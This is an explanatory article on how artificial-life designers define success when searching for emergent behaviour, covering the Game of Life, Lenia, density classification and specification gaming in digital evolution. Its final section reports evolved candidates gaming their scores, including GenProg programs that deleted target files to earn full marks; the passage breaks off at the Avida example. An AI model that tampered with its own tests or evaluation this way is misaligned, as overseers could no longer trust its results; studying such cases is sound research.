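# How artificial-life designers specify success when searching for emergent behaviour

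## Artificial worlds and how they are searched

Artificial-life researchers study life by building lifelike systems, mostly computer simulations but also robots and chemical systems. A typical simulation consists of many small parts that follow simple local rules. Running it can produce large-scale patterns that are not written into the rules, such as shapes that travel across a grid, structures that copy themselves, and flocks that split around an obstacle and rejoin. Researchers call this emergent behaviour, and they find it by running the system because they can seldom predict it from the rules.

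There are far more possible rules than anyone could run and watch, so researchers have partly automated the search. A search program explores a *substrate*, a family of simulated worlds such as all the rules of one type of cellular automaton. It produces *rollouts*, each a single run from a starting state for a fixed number of steps. It also needs a *criterion*, a procedure that decides whether, or how far, a rollout succeeds. Designers often cannot express the target behaviour as a formula, and the search may satisfy the criterion they do write with patterns that nobody wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming.

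### The Game of Life

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together, each according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. The best known is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and Gardner (1970) brought to a wide public in *The Game of Life, Part I*. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours and otherwise stays dead.

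The glider is a pattern of five live cells. Over four steps, seen through a window that does not move (# marks a live cell), it develops like this:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
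```

In the first step, the topmost cell and the left end of the bottom row die because each has only one live neighbour. Two empty cells, one at the left of the middle row and one below the middle of the bottom row, come alive because each has exactly three live neighbours. In the second step, the centre cell has four live neighbours and dies of overcrowding, a corner cell dies of isolation, and two more cells come alive. The pattern is now a mirror image of the original, slightly shifted. Two more steps, each with two deaths and two births, restore the original shape one cell lower and one cell to the right. Cells cannot move, so the word "glider" describes something at a larger scale than the rule does.

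### Lenia

In the Game of Life everything comes in whole units: a cell is on or off, time advances by full steps, and only adjacent cells count. Chan (2019), in *Lenia*, made all three continuous. A site in Lenia holds a number between 0 and 1, its neighbourhood is a disc of some chosen radius, and each update changes it only a little. The update rule is:

A(t + Δt) = clip[ A(t) + Δt × G(K ∗ A(t)) ]

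In the formula, A(t) is the whole grid at time t. The kernel, K, is a set of weights that depend only on distance and form one or more rings around a site. The convolution of the two, K ∗ A(t), gives every site a weighted average of the values around it. The growth mapping, G, turns that average into a growth rate between −1 and 1. The rule adds a small portion Δt of this growth to the site's old value, and the clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. The calculation then repeats on the new grid.

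The growth mapping has a single peak. Chan gives one form as G(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1, where u is the weighted average, μ is the average at which growth is fastest, and σ is the width of the peak. With μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.03, a site's value rises when its average lies between about 0.265 and 0.335 and falls otherwise. As in the Game of Life, a site can decline from having either too few or too many neighbours.

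Conway's rule is a special case in which each of the eight neighbours has a weight of 1 and the cell itself has a weight of one half, for a total of 8.5. G equals 1 when the weighted average lies between 0.28 and 0.42, and −1 otherwise. A dead cell with three live neighbours has an average of 3/8.5, or 0.35, while live cells with two and three live neighbours have averages of 0.29 and 0.41. Only these three cases fall within that range, as Conway's rule requires.

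Chan catalogued more than 400 "species" of self-maintaining patterns, called solitons, in Lenia and grouped them into 18 families. Detecting a soliton automatically takes a series of tests. Lenia's solitons are smooth and fuzzy, and some wander chaotically or change shape as they move, whereas gliders in the Game of Life repeat cell for cell.

### The search loop

Chan found many of the first species by interactive evolution, in which a person picks from candidates the program generates. That became harder when *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (Chan, 2020) added further dimensions, several kernels at once, and several grids, or channels, that influence one another. One moderately complex world of this kind has 105 rule parameters, and a starting pattern 20 sites across in each of its three dimensions takes another 24,000 numbers, which is too many to adjust by hand.

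The program therefore repeats a loop in which it chooses parameters and a starting state, runs the simulation, measures the result, selects what to keep, and varies the selected cases to get new candidates. Chan used four versions. The first draws parameters and patterns at random. The second, a depth-first search, makes small random changes to a soliton's parameters, checks that the pattern still survives, and continues from the changed version, so it can end up far from the original. The third, a breadth-first search, always returns to the original soliton and collects variations on it. The fourth is a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines a pool of candidates and ranks them by a fitness function, a formula that gives each candidate a score that the search tries to raise. Chan's examples of what to score are speed of movement and the size of the oscillation in a pattern's total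 mass.

In all four versions, a pass-or-fail filter first discarded patterns that vanished or filled the whole grid. Chan then looked through the survivors and chose those that were novel, visually appealing or promising for further study. Any programmer could reproduce the filter, but the final choice depended on Chan's judgement. Using both steps, Chan found self-replicating solitons, which the original Lenia had lacked, and patterns that emit smaller patterns.

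### What makes behaviour emergent

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's local rules and external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step. In a closed deterministic system, the external conditions are just the starting state. Bedau intends this as a fact about the system rather than about anyone's ignorance. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

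The standard illustration is the R-pentomino, a starting pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life. When Gardner's column appeared, Conway had followed it for 460 steps and still could not tell whether it would grow for ever. It settles after 1,103 steps, leaving small debris and six gliders moving outwards. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to learn this was to run the pattern. But ordinary reasoning about the final pattern, rather than further simulation, shows that the gliders will keep moving and the debris will stay as it is. Bedau allows for stricter and looser versions of the definition, and its boundary is somewhat vague.

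*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, by Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère, takes the opposite course and makes the observer part of the definition. It proposes a test with three conditions. The first, *design*, is that a designer has built the system by describing local interactions in one language, L1. The second, *observation*, is that an observer who fully knows the design describes the running system's global behaviour in another language, L2. The third, *surprise*, is that the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. The designer and observer may be the same person.

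They applied the test to four systems. Simulated wasps passed; they build convincing nests by placing bricks according to a lookup table. Langton's ant also passed. This simulated insect turns left or right depending on the colour of the square it lands on, and after a long time it begins to lay down an endless repeating "highway". A wall-following robot failed because it was programmed only to seek walls and avoid obstacles, and anyone who knows those two behaviours can deduce the third. Flocking in simulated birds had passed in 1987, but they suggested it might no longer pass by the time of the test, because the technique had become routine in computer graphics.

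Stepney, Polack and Turner objected in *Engineering Emergence* that if emergence requires surprise, gliders are emergent only the first time an observer sees them, and not even then if someone has described them beforehand. They kept the test's two languages but replaced surprise with novelty, meaning that the higher-level description must contain concepts that the lower-level one does not.

### Whether a surprise can be a target

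For someone who wants to search for emergent behaviour, the surprise test seems to make trouble. The argument runs as follows.

1. A behaviour is emergent only if it surprises an observer who knows the design.
2. In a search for a target behaviour, the designer is that observer and has decided beforehand what to look for.
3. Nobody is surprised by the arrival of the thing they were looking for.
4. So no behaviour can be emergent and also be the target of a search.

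Stepney and colleagues would reject the first premise, and Bedau's definition does not need it. But the argument fails even for someone who accepts the test, because the third premise confuses surprise at an outcome with surprise at how local rules produce it. The test concerns the link between L1 and L2. A designer can describe the wanted outcome in L2 and recognise it at once when it appears, yet still have had no idea which local rules would produce it or why these ones do.

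Ronald and Sipper came to much the same view in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, a follow-up to the test. They describe an imaginary engineer who trains a neural network to recognise troublemakers' faces at the door of a city hall. The goal is stated entirely in L2, with faces as input and names as output. The network scores 98.5% in the laboratory and 2.3% on its first day at the door. The engineer traces the failure to a change in the lighting but cannot explain it in terms of neurons and connection weights. Even when the network works, its success surprises anyone who thinks hard about it. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to planning your own surprise birthday party.

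LifeWiki's *Glider*, an article in an online encyclopedia of the Game of Life, describes how Conway's group discovered the glider in late 1969. The group was tracing the R-pentomino by hand, hoping to come across some stream of information. The mathematician Richard Guy had the tedious job of keeping track of the debris. At step 69 he called the others over because "there's a piece that's walking". Nobody had predicted or defined such a pattern, but Guy knew at once that it was worth pointing out.

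This reply has limits, because some outcomes are no easier to recognise than to predict. Unlimited growth has an exact definition, but no finite rollout can show it, since a pattern that has grown for a million steps may stop at the next one. A designer can instead prove that the pattern repeats, as with a "gun" that fires a new glider at regular intervals, but this relies on proof rather than observation. Another problem arises if surprise is part of the definition. A search that reliably finds its target will eventually make the target ordinary, as happened with flocking. This is a reason for designers to prefer Bedau's definition, under which a behaviour remains emergent after people get used to it. Recognition also requires someone or something able to recognise the outcome. Guy could do so at step 69, but a program that counted live cells would have missed it.

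### Three kinds of target

The target determines how much of the recogniser's work a designer can put into a program. Some targets have an exact definition. Others have none, but people recognise them on sight. In the remaining cases, the designer does not know beforehand what the search will find, and wants the result partly for that reason. Ronald and Sipper distinguished three similar cases: engineering problems, which can be stated precisely; studies of behaviour such as flocking, where no fitness function captures what the researcher expects to see; and attempts to create wholly new forms of life.

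Spaceships, which include the glider, are the clearest case of an exact target. Eppstein's *Searching for Spaceships* defines a spaceship as a pattern that reappears in a different position after some number of steps, p. If it has moved x cells across and y cells up or down, its speed is the larger distance divided by p, written as a fraction of c, the fastest speed at which anything can spread on the grid. The glider moves one cell diagonally in four steps, so its speed is c/4. The definition excludes oscillators, which repeat without moving, and "puffers", which move but leave a trail behind them.

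A computer can quickly check whether a pattern meets the definition of a spaceship, but finding such patterns is harder. In the Game of Life, testing small patterns one by one had found only spaceships with speeds of c/2 and c/4. Dean Hickerson's backtracking program of 1989 found spaceships at c/3 and 2c/5, and in 1996 Tim Coe's program found one at c/5 after 38 weeks of processor time. Part of the difficulty is that the definition is all-or-nothing. As Eppstein notes, a searcher has no usable estimate of how far an unfinished pattern is from being a spaceship, and several standard search methods need such an estimate.

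Eppstein's program, gfind, does not run candidates and wait. It treats the definition as a set of equations. Suppose the wanted ship moves k cells down in p steps, where k and p have no common factor. Slide the grid upwards by k/p of a cell at every step, and the ship stays in place and merely repeats. The rows of all its p phases now lie at different heights, so the program can merge them into one long list, r[1], r[2] and so on. Any three adjacent rows of a Life pattern determine the middle row one step later, which gives a condition on the list:

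r[i − p + k] = evolve(r[i − 2p], r[i − p], r[i])

The program starts with a list of 2p empty rows and adds one row at a time, keeping only rows that satisfy the condition. When the last 2p rows are empty again, the list contains a complete spaceship. The program explores all the partial lists level by level until memory runs out, then searches ahead from each one and deletes those that lead only to dead ends.

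The best-known ship found by gfind is the "weekender", which moves two cells every seven steps. Assuming left-right symmetry let the search use rows only nine cells wide, but this still left 2 to the power 2 × 7 × 9, or 2^126, possible states, though most of them could never arise from an empty start. A random search would have been unlikely to find the ship, since LifeWiki notes that only a few of the basic spaceships have ever appeared from random starting patterns. gfind also found new ships in thousands of other rules. Eppstein used such results on the web page *Which "Life"-Like Systems Have Gliders?* to dispute the physicist Stephen Wolfram's view that complex behaviour like that of the Game of Life was rare in rules of this type. Moving patterns turned out to be common. Counting can settle such a dispute only because both sides can agree on the definition of a glider.

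Even with spaceships exactly defined, Eppstein left open whether any procedure can decide if an arbitrary rule of this type has a spaceship of a given speed. He also expected that there are ships with large size, long period and little internal structure, but none were known and he knew of no effective way to look for them. Searching for an exact target still led to an unexpected discovery. One ship that gfind found in the Diamoeba rule had a middle section that could stretch to any length, and David Bell noticed that two copies placed back to back fill the whole plane with live cells. This settled a question that the search had not been set up to answer, and for which Hickerson had offered a $50 bounty in 1993.

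"A lifelike agent" is a target of the second kind. Most people who watch Lenia would agree on some clear examples and could name signs to look for, such as a pattern holding together, moving and responding to what it meets, but these signs are not the same as being an agent. In one of Chan's three-dimensional worlds, long coiled solitons lie among small round ones that do not move. When the growing end of a coil reaches a round one, it absorbs it and becomes slightly longer, and it also bends a little towards others within reach. Chan named the two kinds "snakes" and "food dots" and wrote that the bending gives an *illusion* of pursuit. We cannot tell from the update rule or a viewer's impression whether an agent is there, so a designer who wants to search for agents has to replace that impression with a measurable proxy.

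"Something interesting" is vaguer still, because it does not name a type of thing to recognise. What counts depends on what the observer has already seen, so the standard has to change with every find if a search is to keep producing interesting things, a capacity researchers call open-endedness. Conway faced an early version of this problem when he chose the rule of the Game of Life. Gardner's original column gave the aim as unpredictable behaviour, and the reprinted version made it "both interesting and unpredictable". Conway's working conditions were more definite. No starting pattern should have a simple proof that it grows without limit, but some patterns should apparently do so, and some simple ones should change for a long time before they die out, freeze or begin to repeat. None of these conditions concerned moving patterns. Even these conditions depended on an observer, because "simple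 proof" and "apparently" refer to what a person can show or see.

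## Success as a score on a stated task

A fitness function suits a designer who can say what a system should achieve but not how. In a cellular automaton, a rule consists of many small entries, each of which sets one cell for one step. No entry is right or wrong by itself, because the behaviour comes from many entries acting together over hundreds of steps. The fitness function therefore has to score the outcome of a full rollout, and the search has to find by trial which changes to the rule improve the score.

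Nearly all early candidates fail, so the score must distinguish those that fail slightly less badly from the rest. Candidates must also be tested on starting states varied enough that they cannot do well by luck or by a shortcut. In the best-studied example, density classification, most searches ended with a candidate that relied on a shortcut.

### Density classification

The task uses a ring of cells, each 0 or 1. Every cell should end in whichever state was in the majority at the start. The correct answer therefore depends on the whole ring. An ordinary program would count the 1s and 0s, but here each cell stores only its own state and can read only the states of its near neighbours.

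In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das used rings of 149 cells, an odd number that rules out ties. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of three neighbours on either side. Seven cells can form 128 patterns, so a rule is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 possible rules. The obvious rule, where each cell adopts the majority state of its seven, failed on all 10,000 starting states. It turns the ring into solid blocks of 0s and 1s, and the boundaries between them don't move.

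The search used a genetic algorithm, which began with 100 random rules. In each generation it ran every rule on 100 new starting states, for at most 298 steps each, and computed:

F(rule) = (starting states classified correctly) / 100

A state counted as correct only if every cell ended with the right value. The algorithm copied the best 20 rules into the next generation. It filled the other 80 places by splicing together pairs of those 20 and flipping each bit with a probability of 0.016. Each run lasted 100 generations, and the researchers made 300 runs.

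The proportion of 1s in the training states was spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so many states were easy to classify. For the final test, the researchers set each cell to 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. In about two-thirds of such states, between 69 and 80 of the 149 cells are 1s, which makes the majority hard to detect.

In 11 runs, the best rules gave the same answer for almost every starting state and were right half the time. In 280 runs, the search produced "block-expanding" rules. One of these fills the ring with 0s unless it contains a block of at least seven adjacent 1s, which then grows to fill the ring. Long blocks of 1s are more likely when 1s are in the majority, so such rules typically had a fitness of about 0.9. But they don't compare the number of 1s with the number of 0s, and the rule described here had an accuracy of only 0.643 on states where each cell was set by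 a coin toss. The gap between fitness and accuracy fits Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target.

The shortcut fails on larger rings. If each cell is set by a coin toss, a ring of 149 cells contains a run of seven 1s a little less than half the time. A ring of 999 cells contains one about 98% of the time, whether 1s or 0s are slightly more common, so the run no longer indicates which is in the majority.

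| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of seven cells | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same answer every time | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Block-expanding | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| Particle-based, best of the 300 runs | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Particle-based, later genetic programming | 0.828 | 0.765 | 0.723 |
| Particle-based, later coevolution | 0.863 | 0.822 | 0.804 |

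The remaining nine runs produced rules that compare the sizes of whole regions. The best of them also begins by forming solid blocks. A border with 1s on its left and 0s on its right stays still, but where 0s are on the left and 1s on the right, a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s opens between the blocks and spreads into both at one cell per step. The checkerboard covers the smaller block first. Its collision with that block's far border creates a new border, which moves back at three cells per step and replaces the checkerboard with the state of the larger block.

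Suppose the ring has settled into one block of 89 0s and one of 60 1s. After 60 steps the checkerboard has covered all the 1s and is 120 cells wide. The new border follows the edge still advancing through the 0s and gains two cells on it per step. It catches up after another 60 steps, leaving every cell 0.

Crutchfield and colleagues call these borders particles, because they move at fixed speeds and their collisions have fixed results. To check that the particles account for the computation, they built a model containing only the particles' frequencies, speeds and collisions. It predicted an accuracy of 0.775 for this rule, the same as the measured value, and its predictions for most of the rule's ancestors were within a few per cent of the measured values.

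The rule's ancestry also shows that fitness tracked ability only loosely. At generation 13 the ancestor was a block-expanding rule with a fitness of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.513, barely better than guessing. By generation 18 the fitness had reached 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement, but the accuracy was only 0.691. The checkerboard first appeared at generation 8, when it did nothing useful. When the researchers changed the two table entries that sustain it, the fitness stayed at 0.61. A score for useful parts would therefore have given the checkerboard no credit at that stage. At generation 17, suppressing it cut the accuracy from 0.595 to 0.54.

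Others later improved the search. A genetic programming method reached 0.828 using about 2,500 times as much computation. Juillé and Pollack evolved the starting states alongside the rules, favouring densities that best distinguished between the current rules. More of their runs produced particle-based rules, and the best reached 0.863. Choosing more informative test cases therefore helped with the saturation that had made a fitness of 0.98 uninformative.

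Partial credit made less difference in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993), which scored each rollout by the fraction of cells that ended in the right state. Thirty runs with this scoring produced block-expanding rules, and 30 more with all-or-nothing scoring produced essentially the same ones. Early tests with a small, unchanging set of starting states and a fixed stopping time also produced a cruder case of specification gaming, in which some rules switched the whole ring between all 0s and all 1s at every step and happened to be right when the score was taken. The researchers responded by drawing the number of steps at random, with an average of 320.

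### Why no rule is perfect

The best rule in the table still fails on about one coin-toss state in seven, and no search could remove every error. A 1995 proof showed that no single two-state rule classifies every starting state on rings of every size. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, 2011) gives an argument that also covers rules with random updates. The argument shows that a perfect rule, if one existed, could never change the number of 1s.

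Suppose a perfect rule turns a ring of 11 cells with six 1s into a ring with seven 1s in one step. A larger ring made of 100 copies of the original pattern, followed by 101 more cells, all 0, has 600 1s and 601 0s, so the right answer is 0. In one step every copy gains a 1, apart from small differences at the two ends of the row of copies, where the neighbours differ. The ring now has nearly 700 1s out of 1,201 cells. A perfect rule must also classify this new state correctly, so it goes on to all 1s, which is the wrong answer for the larger ring's starting state.

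The same construction works for any gain or loss, with enough 0s or 1s added to make the vote close. A perfect rule must therefore keep the number of 1s constant. But the task requires turning a mixed ring into all 0s or all 1s, which such a rule can never do, so no perfect rule exists. The result extends to grids of more dimensions. Random updates cannot reduce the chance of error to zero, but they can make it as small as anyone likes, as *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016) notes for one-dimensional rules.

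In *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, Fukś made the task solvable with a small change, running two simple rules in succession. Under rule 184, each 1 moves right whenever the next cell is 0. This spreads the 1s out without changing their number, until only the majority state has cells side by side. Rule 232, a majority vote among three cells, then expands those groups until they fill the ring. The answer is always right, but something outside the grid has to count the steps and switch the rules.

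Rule 184 alone is enough if the designer accepts a different output. It leaves a checkerboard interrupted only by blocks of the majority state, from which an observer can read the answer. The impossibility thus comes partly from requiring every cell to display the result.

### The edge of chaos

Norman Packard had used density classification in 1988 to test a claim about rules in general. Christopher Langton had proposed describing a rule by one number, lambda (λ). The user picks one cell state as "quiescent", usually 0, and computes:

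λ = (Kⁿ − q) / Kⁿ

K is the number of states a cell can have, n is the number of cells in a neighbourhood, and q is the number of table entries whose output is the quiescent state. For a two-state rule, λ is the fraction of table entries whose output is 1. The Game of Life's table has 512 entries, of which 56 are births and 84 are survivals, so its λ is 140/512, or about 0.27.

Langton sampled random rules at different values of λ. As λ rose from 0, typical behaviour went from freezing to repeating, then to long-lived complex patterns, and finally to apparent randomness. Langton suggested that rules capable of complex computation were most likely to be found near the critical values, where order gives way to chaos. For the 128-entry rules of density classification, Packard placed these values at roughly 0.25 and 0.80. There are two critical values because swapping 0s and 1s throughout a rule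 does not change its kind of behaviour.

Packard then evolved rules for the task. After 100 generations they clustered around 0.23 and 0.83, which he took as evidence that evolution favours rules near the "edge of chaos" when a task needs complex computation.

Mitchell and colleagues could not reproduce Packard's result. In their 30 runs, the rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57. *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, by Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, reports that about 66% of Packard's final rules lay in the bands around the critical values, compared with 5 of the 3,000 from Mitchell and colleagues' runs.

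They also had a reason to expect values near one half, because the task treats 0s and 1s alike. A rule with fewer 1s than 0s in its table will reduce the number of 1s on some states where 1s have the majority, and may tip the majority the wrong way. Capcarrère and Sipper (2001), in *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata*, proved that a rule must have a λ of exactly one half to classify density perfectly, even when the designer allows other forms of output. A rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand for another purpose has this value. It scored about 0.98 under the 1993 fitness function, higher than any rule those runs evolved.

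Random mutation and splicing drew the population towards equal numbers of 1s and 0s even when the researchers switched selection off, because most possible rule tables are close to that balance. The block-expanding shortcut explains why there were still two peaks. A rule that expands blocks of 1s must avoid creating such blocks by accident, and it is less likely to create them if its table has more 0s. Rules that expand blocks of 0s need more 1s for the same reason.

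The researchers never established why Packard's rules had clustered elsewhere. They suspected features of his algorithm, such as a higher mutation rate and the regular addition of new random rules. They also did not rule out a link between computation and the transition to chaos. Their stronger objection was to the test, because good performance on any one task requires its own range of λ. A score on density classification is therefore weak evidence of where capable rules lie in general.

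### Unpredictable halting

Some designers look for rules that support lifelike patterns without giving them a task to solve, so they need a proxy for how promising a rule is. Davis and Bongard (2022), in *Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular Automata for Halting Unpredictability*, looked for continuous rules that support gliders, broadly meaning any moving pattern. They used Glaberish, a variant of Lenia that applies one growth function to empty sites and another to filled ones, and blends the two for values in between. Like Conway, they wanted rules that make it hard to predict which patterns will vanish and which will keep growing.

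They turned this into two fitness functions. The sophisticated one trained three neural networks for every candidate rule to predict whether a given grid would be empty after a set number of steps. The worse the networks' average accuracy, the higher the rule's fitness. The simple one measured the proportion p of grids that still had activity at the end. A rule lost fitness in proportion to (p − 0.5)², so the ideal rule emptied exactly half its grids.

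A further search looked for gliders under the selected rules. It rewarded a pattern for moving its centre of mass, penalised changes in the grid's average value, and heavily penalised disappearance. As a check, Davis and Bongard ran this search on 17 known Lenia rules and found gliders in all 17.

Both proxies led to rules with gliders. Davis and Bongard say that the simple one seemed to find just as many and needed far less computation, since it trained no networks. Of the four evolved rules described in detail, three came from the simple proxy. One randomly selected rule also supported a moving pattern, but the pattern changed shape several times and then broke down. Because these are examples rather than measured success rates, the evidence favours the simple proxy mainly because it needs less computation.

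Later measurements also cast doubt on whether an even balance matters. One rule chosen by the simple proxy emptied about 98% of a batch of random grids in the second 512 steps and another emptied none, yet both supported gliders.

### Growing a target image

Genetic algorithms change a rule and test whether the score improves. If every part of a cellular automaton is a smooth function, a program can instead calculate how each parameter affected the final score and adjust them all at once. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) used this method to train an automaton to grow a target image, such as a lizard, from a single live cell. Each cell holds 16 numbers, four for its colour and opacity and twelve with no fixed meaning. Every cell runs the same small neural network, which computes the cell's next change from its own numbers and those of its neighbours.

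The program ran the grid for a random number of steps T, between 64 and 96, and computed a loss, a score that training tries to lower:

L = average over all pixels of (colour and opacity at step T − target values)²

Training then worked backwards through the steps to correct the network. The loss did not measure anything after step 96. The trained networks produced the image on time, but their behaviour afterwards varied from one training run to the next. Some images decayed, some kept growing past their outline, and a few happened to be almost stable. Varying the stopping time within such a short window was not enough to make the image last.

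To make the image persist, the researchers kept the formula and changed the starting states. They stored 1,024 grids in a pool, drew some for each round of training, and put the results back. A later round could therefore start with a finished lizard, and the network had to produce the same lizard 64 to 96 steps later. In each round they replaced the worst grid with a single cell so that the network could still grow the image from scratch. Over many rounds the image became an attractor, a state the system returns to from similar states.

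Because incomplete and distorted images also entered the pool, the networks learned to correct some errors and could repair some damage absent from their training. To make regrowth more reliable, the researchers erased random circular patches from some of the best grids before a round began, so that any damage left at the end added to the loss. The target image stayed the same, but the choice of starting states determined whether a network learned to grow, maintain or repair it.

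### Solitons as a by-product

Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, obtained solitons in Lenia from a reward that does not define them. Their system, CARL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. CARL watches a Lenia grid as it runs. At each step it can add a little mass within a small disc, remove some, or do nothing, where mass means the sum of all the values on the grid. At each step it receives:

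r = −√(|M − τ| / N) − c × a

M is the current mass, τ is the target mass, N is the number of sites, c is the penalty for an intervention, and a is 1 if the agent intervened and 0 otherwise. Training used a 64 by 64 grid, so a mass 25 units from the target adds a penalty of 5/64, or about 0.08, per step. With c set at 0.1, intervening at every step is penalized more than leaving that error alone. The solution with the lowest penalty is a pattern that maintains the target mass by itself, as a soliton can in Lenia.

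The agent trained on target masses from 0 to 200, charges from 0 to 0.2, and 85 update rules that the researchers chose because they support many kinds of soliton. Each rollout began from random blobs of mass and lasted 150 steps. To test the results, the researchers ran the final grids for 5,000 more steps without intervention, then applied a soliton filter based on the remaining mass.

CARL produced solitons at a high rate, especially for target masses between 100 and 150, and the solitons' mass followed the target closely. It had a higher overall success rate than programs that did nothing, acted at random, or added and removed mass by a fixed formula, and it found at least one soliton under more update rules. The formula-based programs also had access to the total mass, but could not learn where to place it. CARL also found solitons under rules it had not been trained on, though its success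 varied widely from rule to rule.

The evidence that the penalty on interventions produces the solitons is less direct. In the tests, changing the penalty, c, had little effect on how often solitons formed. Cvjetko and colleagues speculate that varying c was crucial during training, because the agent could explore when interventions carried no penalty, while a high penalty pushed it towards patterns that sustain themselves. They also acknowledge that the reward still depends on a designer's intuition about Lenia. The designer had to know that rewarding the agent for holding a certain mass with little intervention would favour solitons, and used similar knowledge to select the training rules.

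At very low target masses, almost no solitons formed, probably because so little mass cannot sustain itself. At high target masses, CARL made several solitons whose combined mass met the target. The reward depends only on total mass, so this fully solves the stated task. The result also suited the researchers, who wanted local, lasting patterns of any kind. A designer who raised the target mass hoping for one large soliton would have needed a different reward.

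## How unintended patterns earn high scores

A search program selects candidates only by their score, so it treats one that raises the score in an unplanned way the same as one that does what the designer intended. If the unplanned way is simpler, random variation will probably produce it first.

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts of unexpected results from digital evolution, in which a program copies, varies and selects candidates inside a computer. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and published 32 from the 90 submissions. Because they picked a "greatest hits", the collection shows how such results arise but not how often. In some cases the scoring formula measured the wrong quantity. In others the simulated world had a fault, or the candidates altered or detected the evaluation.

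### A formula for the wrong quantity

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and used this score:

F = average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds

Sims's creatures evolved to be tall and rigid. They fell over at the start of each trial, which turned their height into speed, and some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims kept the scoring formula but let each creature settle before measurement began, so falling no longer raised its score.

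Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced motionless towers, whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had begun nearest the ground. Some creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as well. When he watched them, he saw that they were made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Neither formula required the whole body to be off the ground at once. A closer formula would measure the height of the body's lowest point at each moment and use the highest value as the score.

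GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving its code, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

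A sound scoring formula can also fail if the test cases contain a pattern. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks that learn during their lifetime which objects are food and which are poison. They rewarded or punished each network for what it ate, and changed which objects were food every generation so evolution could not build in the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by eating every second object. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

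Experts also leave out limits they take for granted. One evolved lens system performed twice as well as two designs previously thought to be probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a standard geological criterion as the score. The highest-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

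### Faults in the simulated world

Some of Sims's simulated creatures scored well because of errors in his physics simulator. It used the Euler method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each small time step. This works well for ordinary motion, but errors build up when motion is fast. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors added energy, and they shot through the water at impossible speeds. In the jumping trials, a creature that knocked two of its own corners together could trigger a collision error that threw it into the air. After Sims corrected these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

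Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots to move across a floor. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. The robots evolved into bodies of only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the floor before the simulator checked for contact, and the force it applied to push them out made the robots vibrate along the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for setting the time step, which made the movement more realistic.

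In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favoured low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. The solutions applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

Fixing one fault in a scoring function may only expose another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the score. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Their model had worked well for the arrangements physicists normally consider, but the search could also produce others.

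### Candidates that change or detect the evaluation

The GenProg researchers scored evolved programs by how closely their output matched target files stored on the computer. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they plainly did not work. One program had deleted the target files, and because the scoring code gave full marks when it found no file to compare with, every other program then got full marks too. The researchers eventually stopped such exploits by changing the scoring or what programs were allowed to do.

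The organisms in Avida are small self-copying programs that compete for space and processing time. Charles Ofria wanted to study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from getting any faster at copying themselves. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and applied a filter:

discard the mutant if its replication rate > its parent's replication rate

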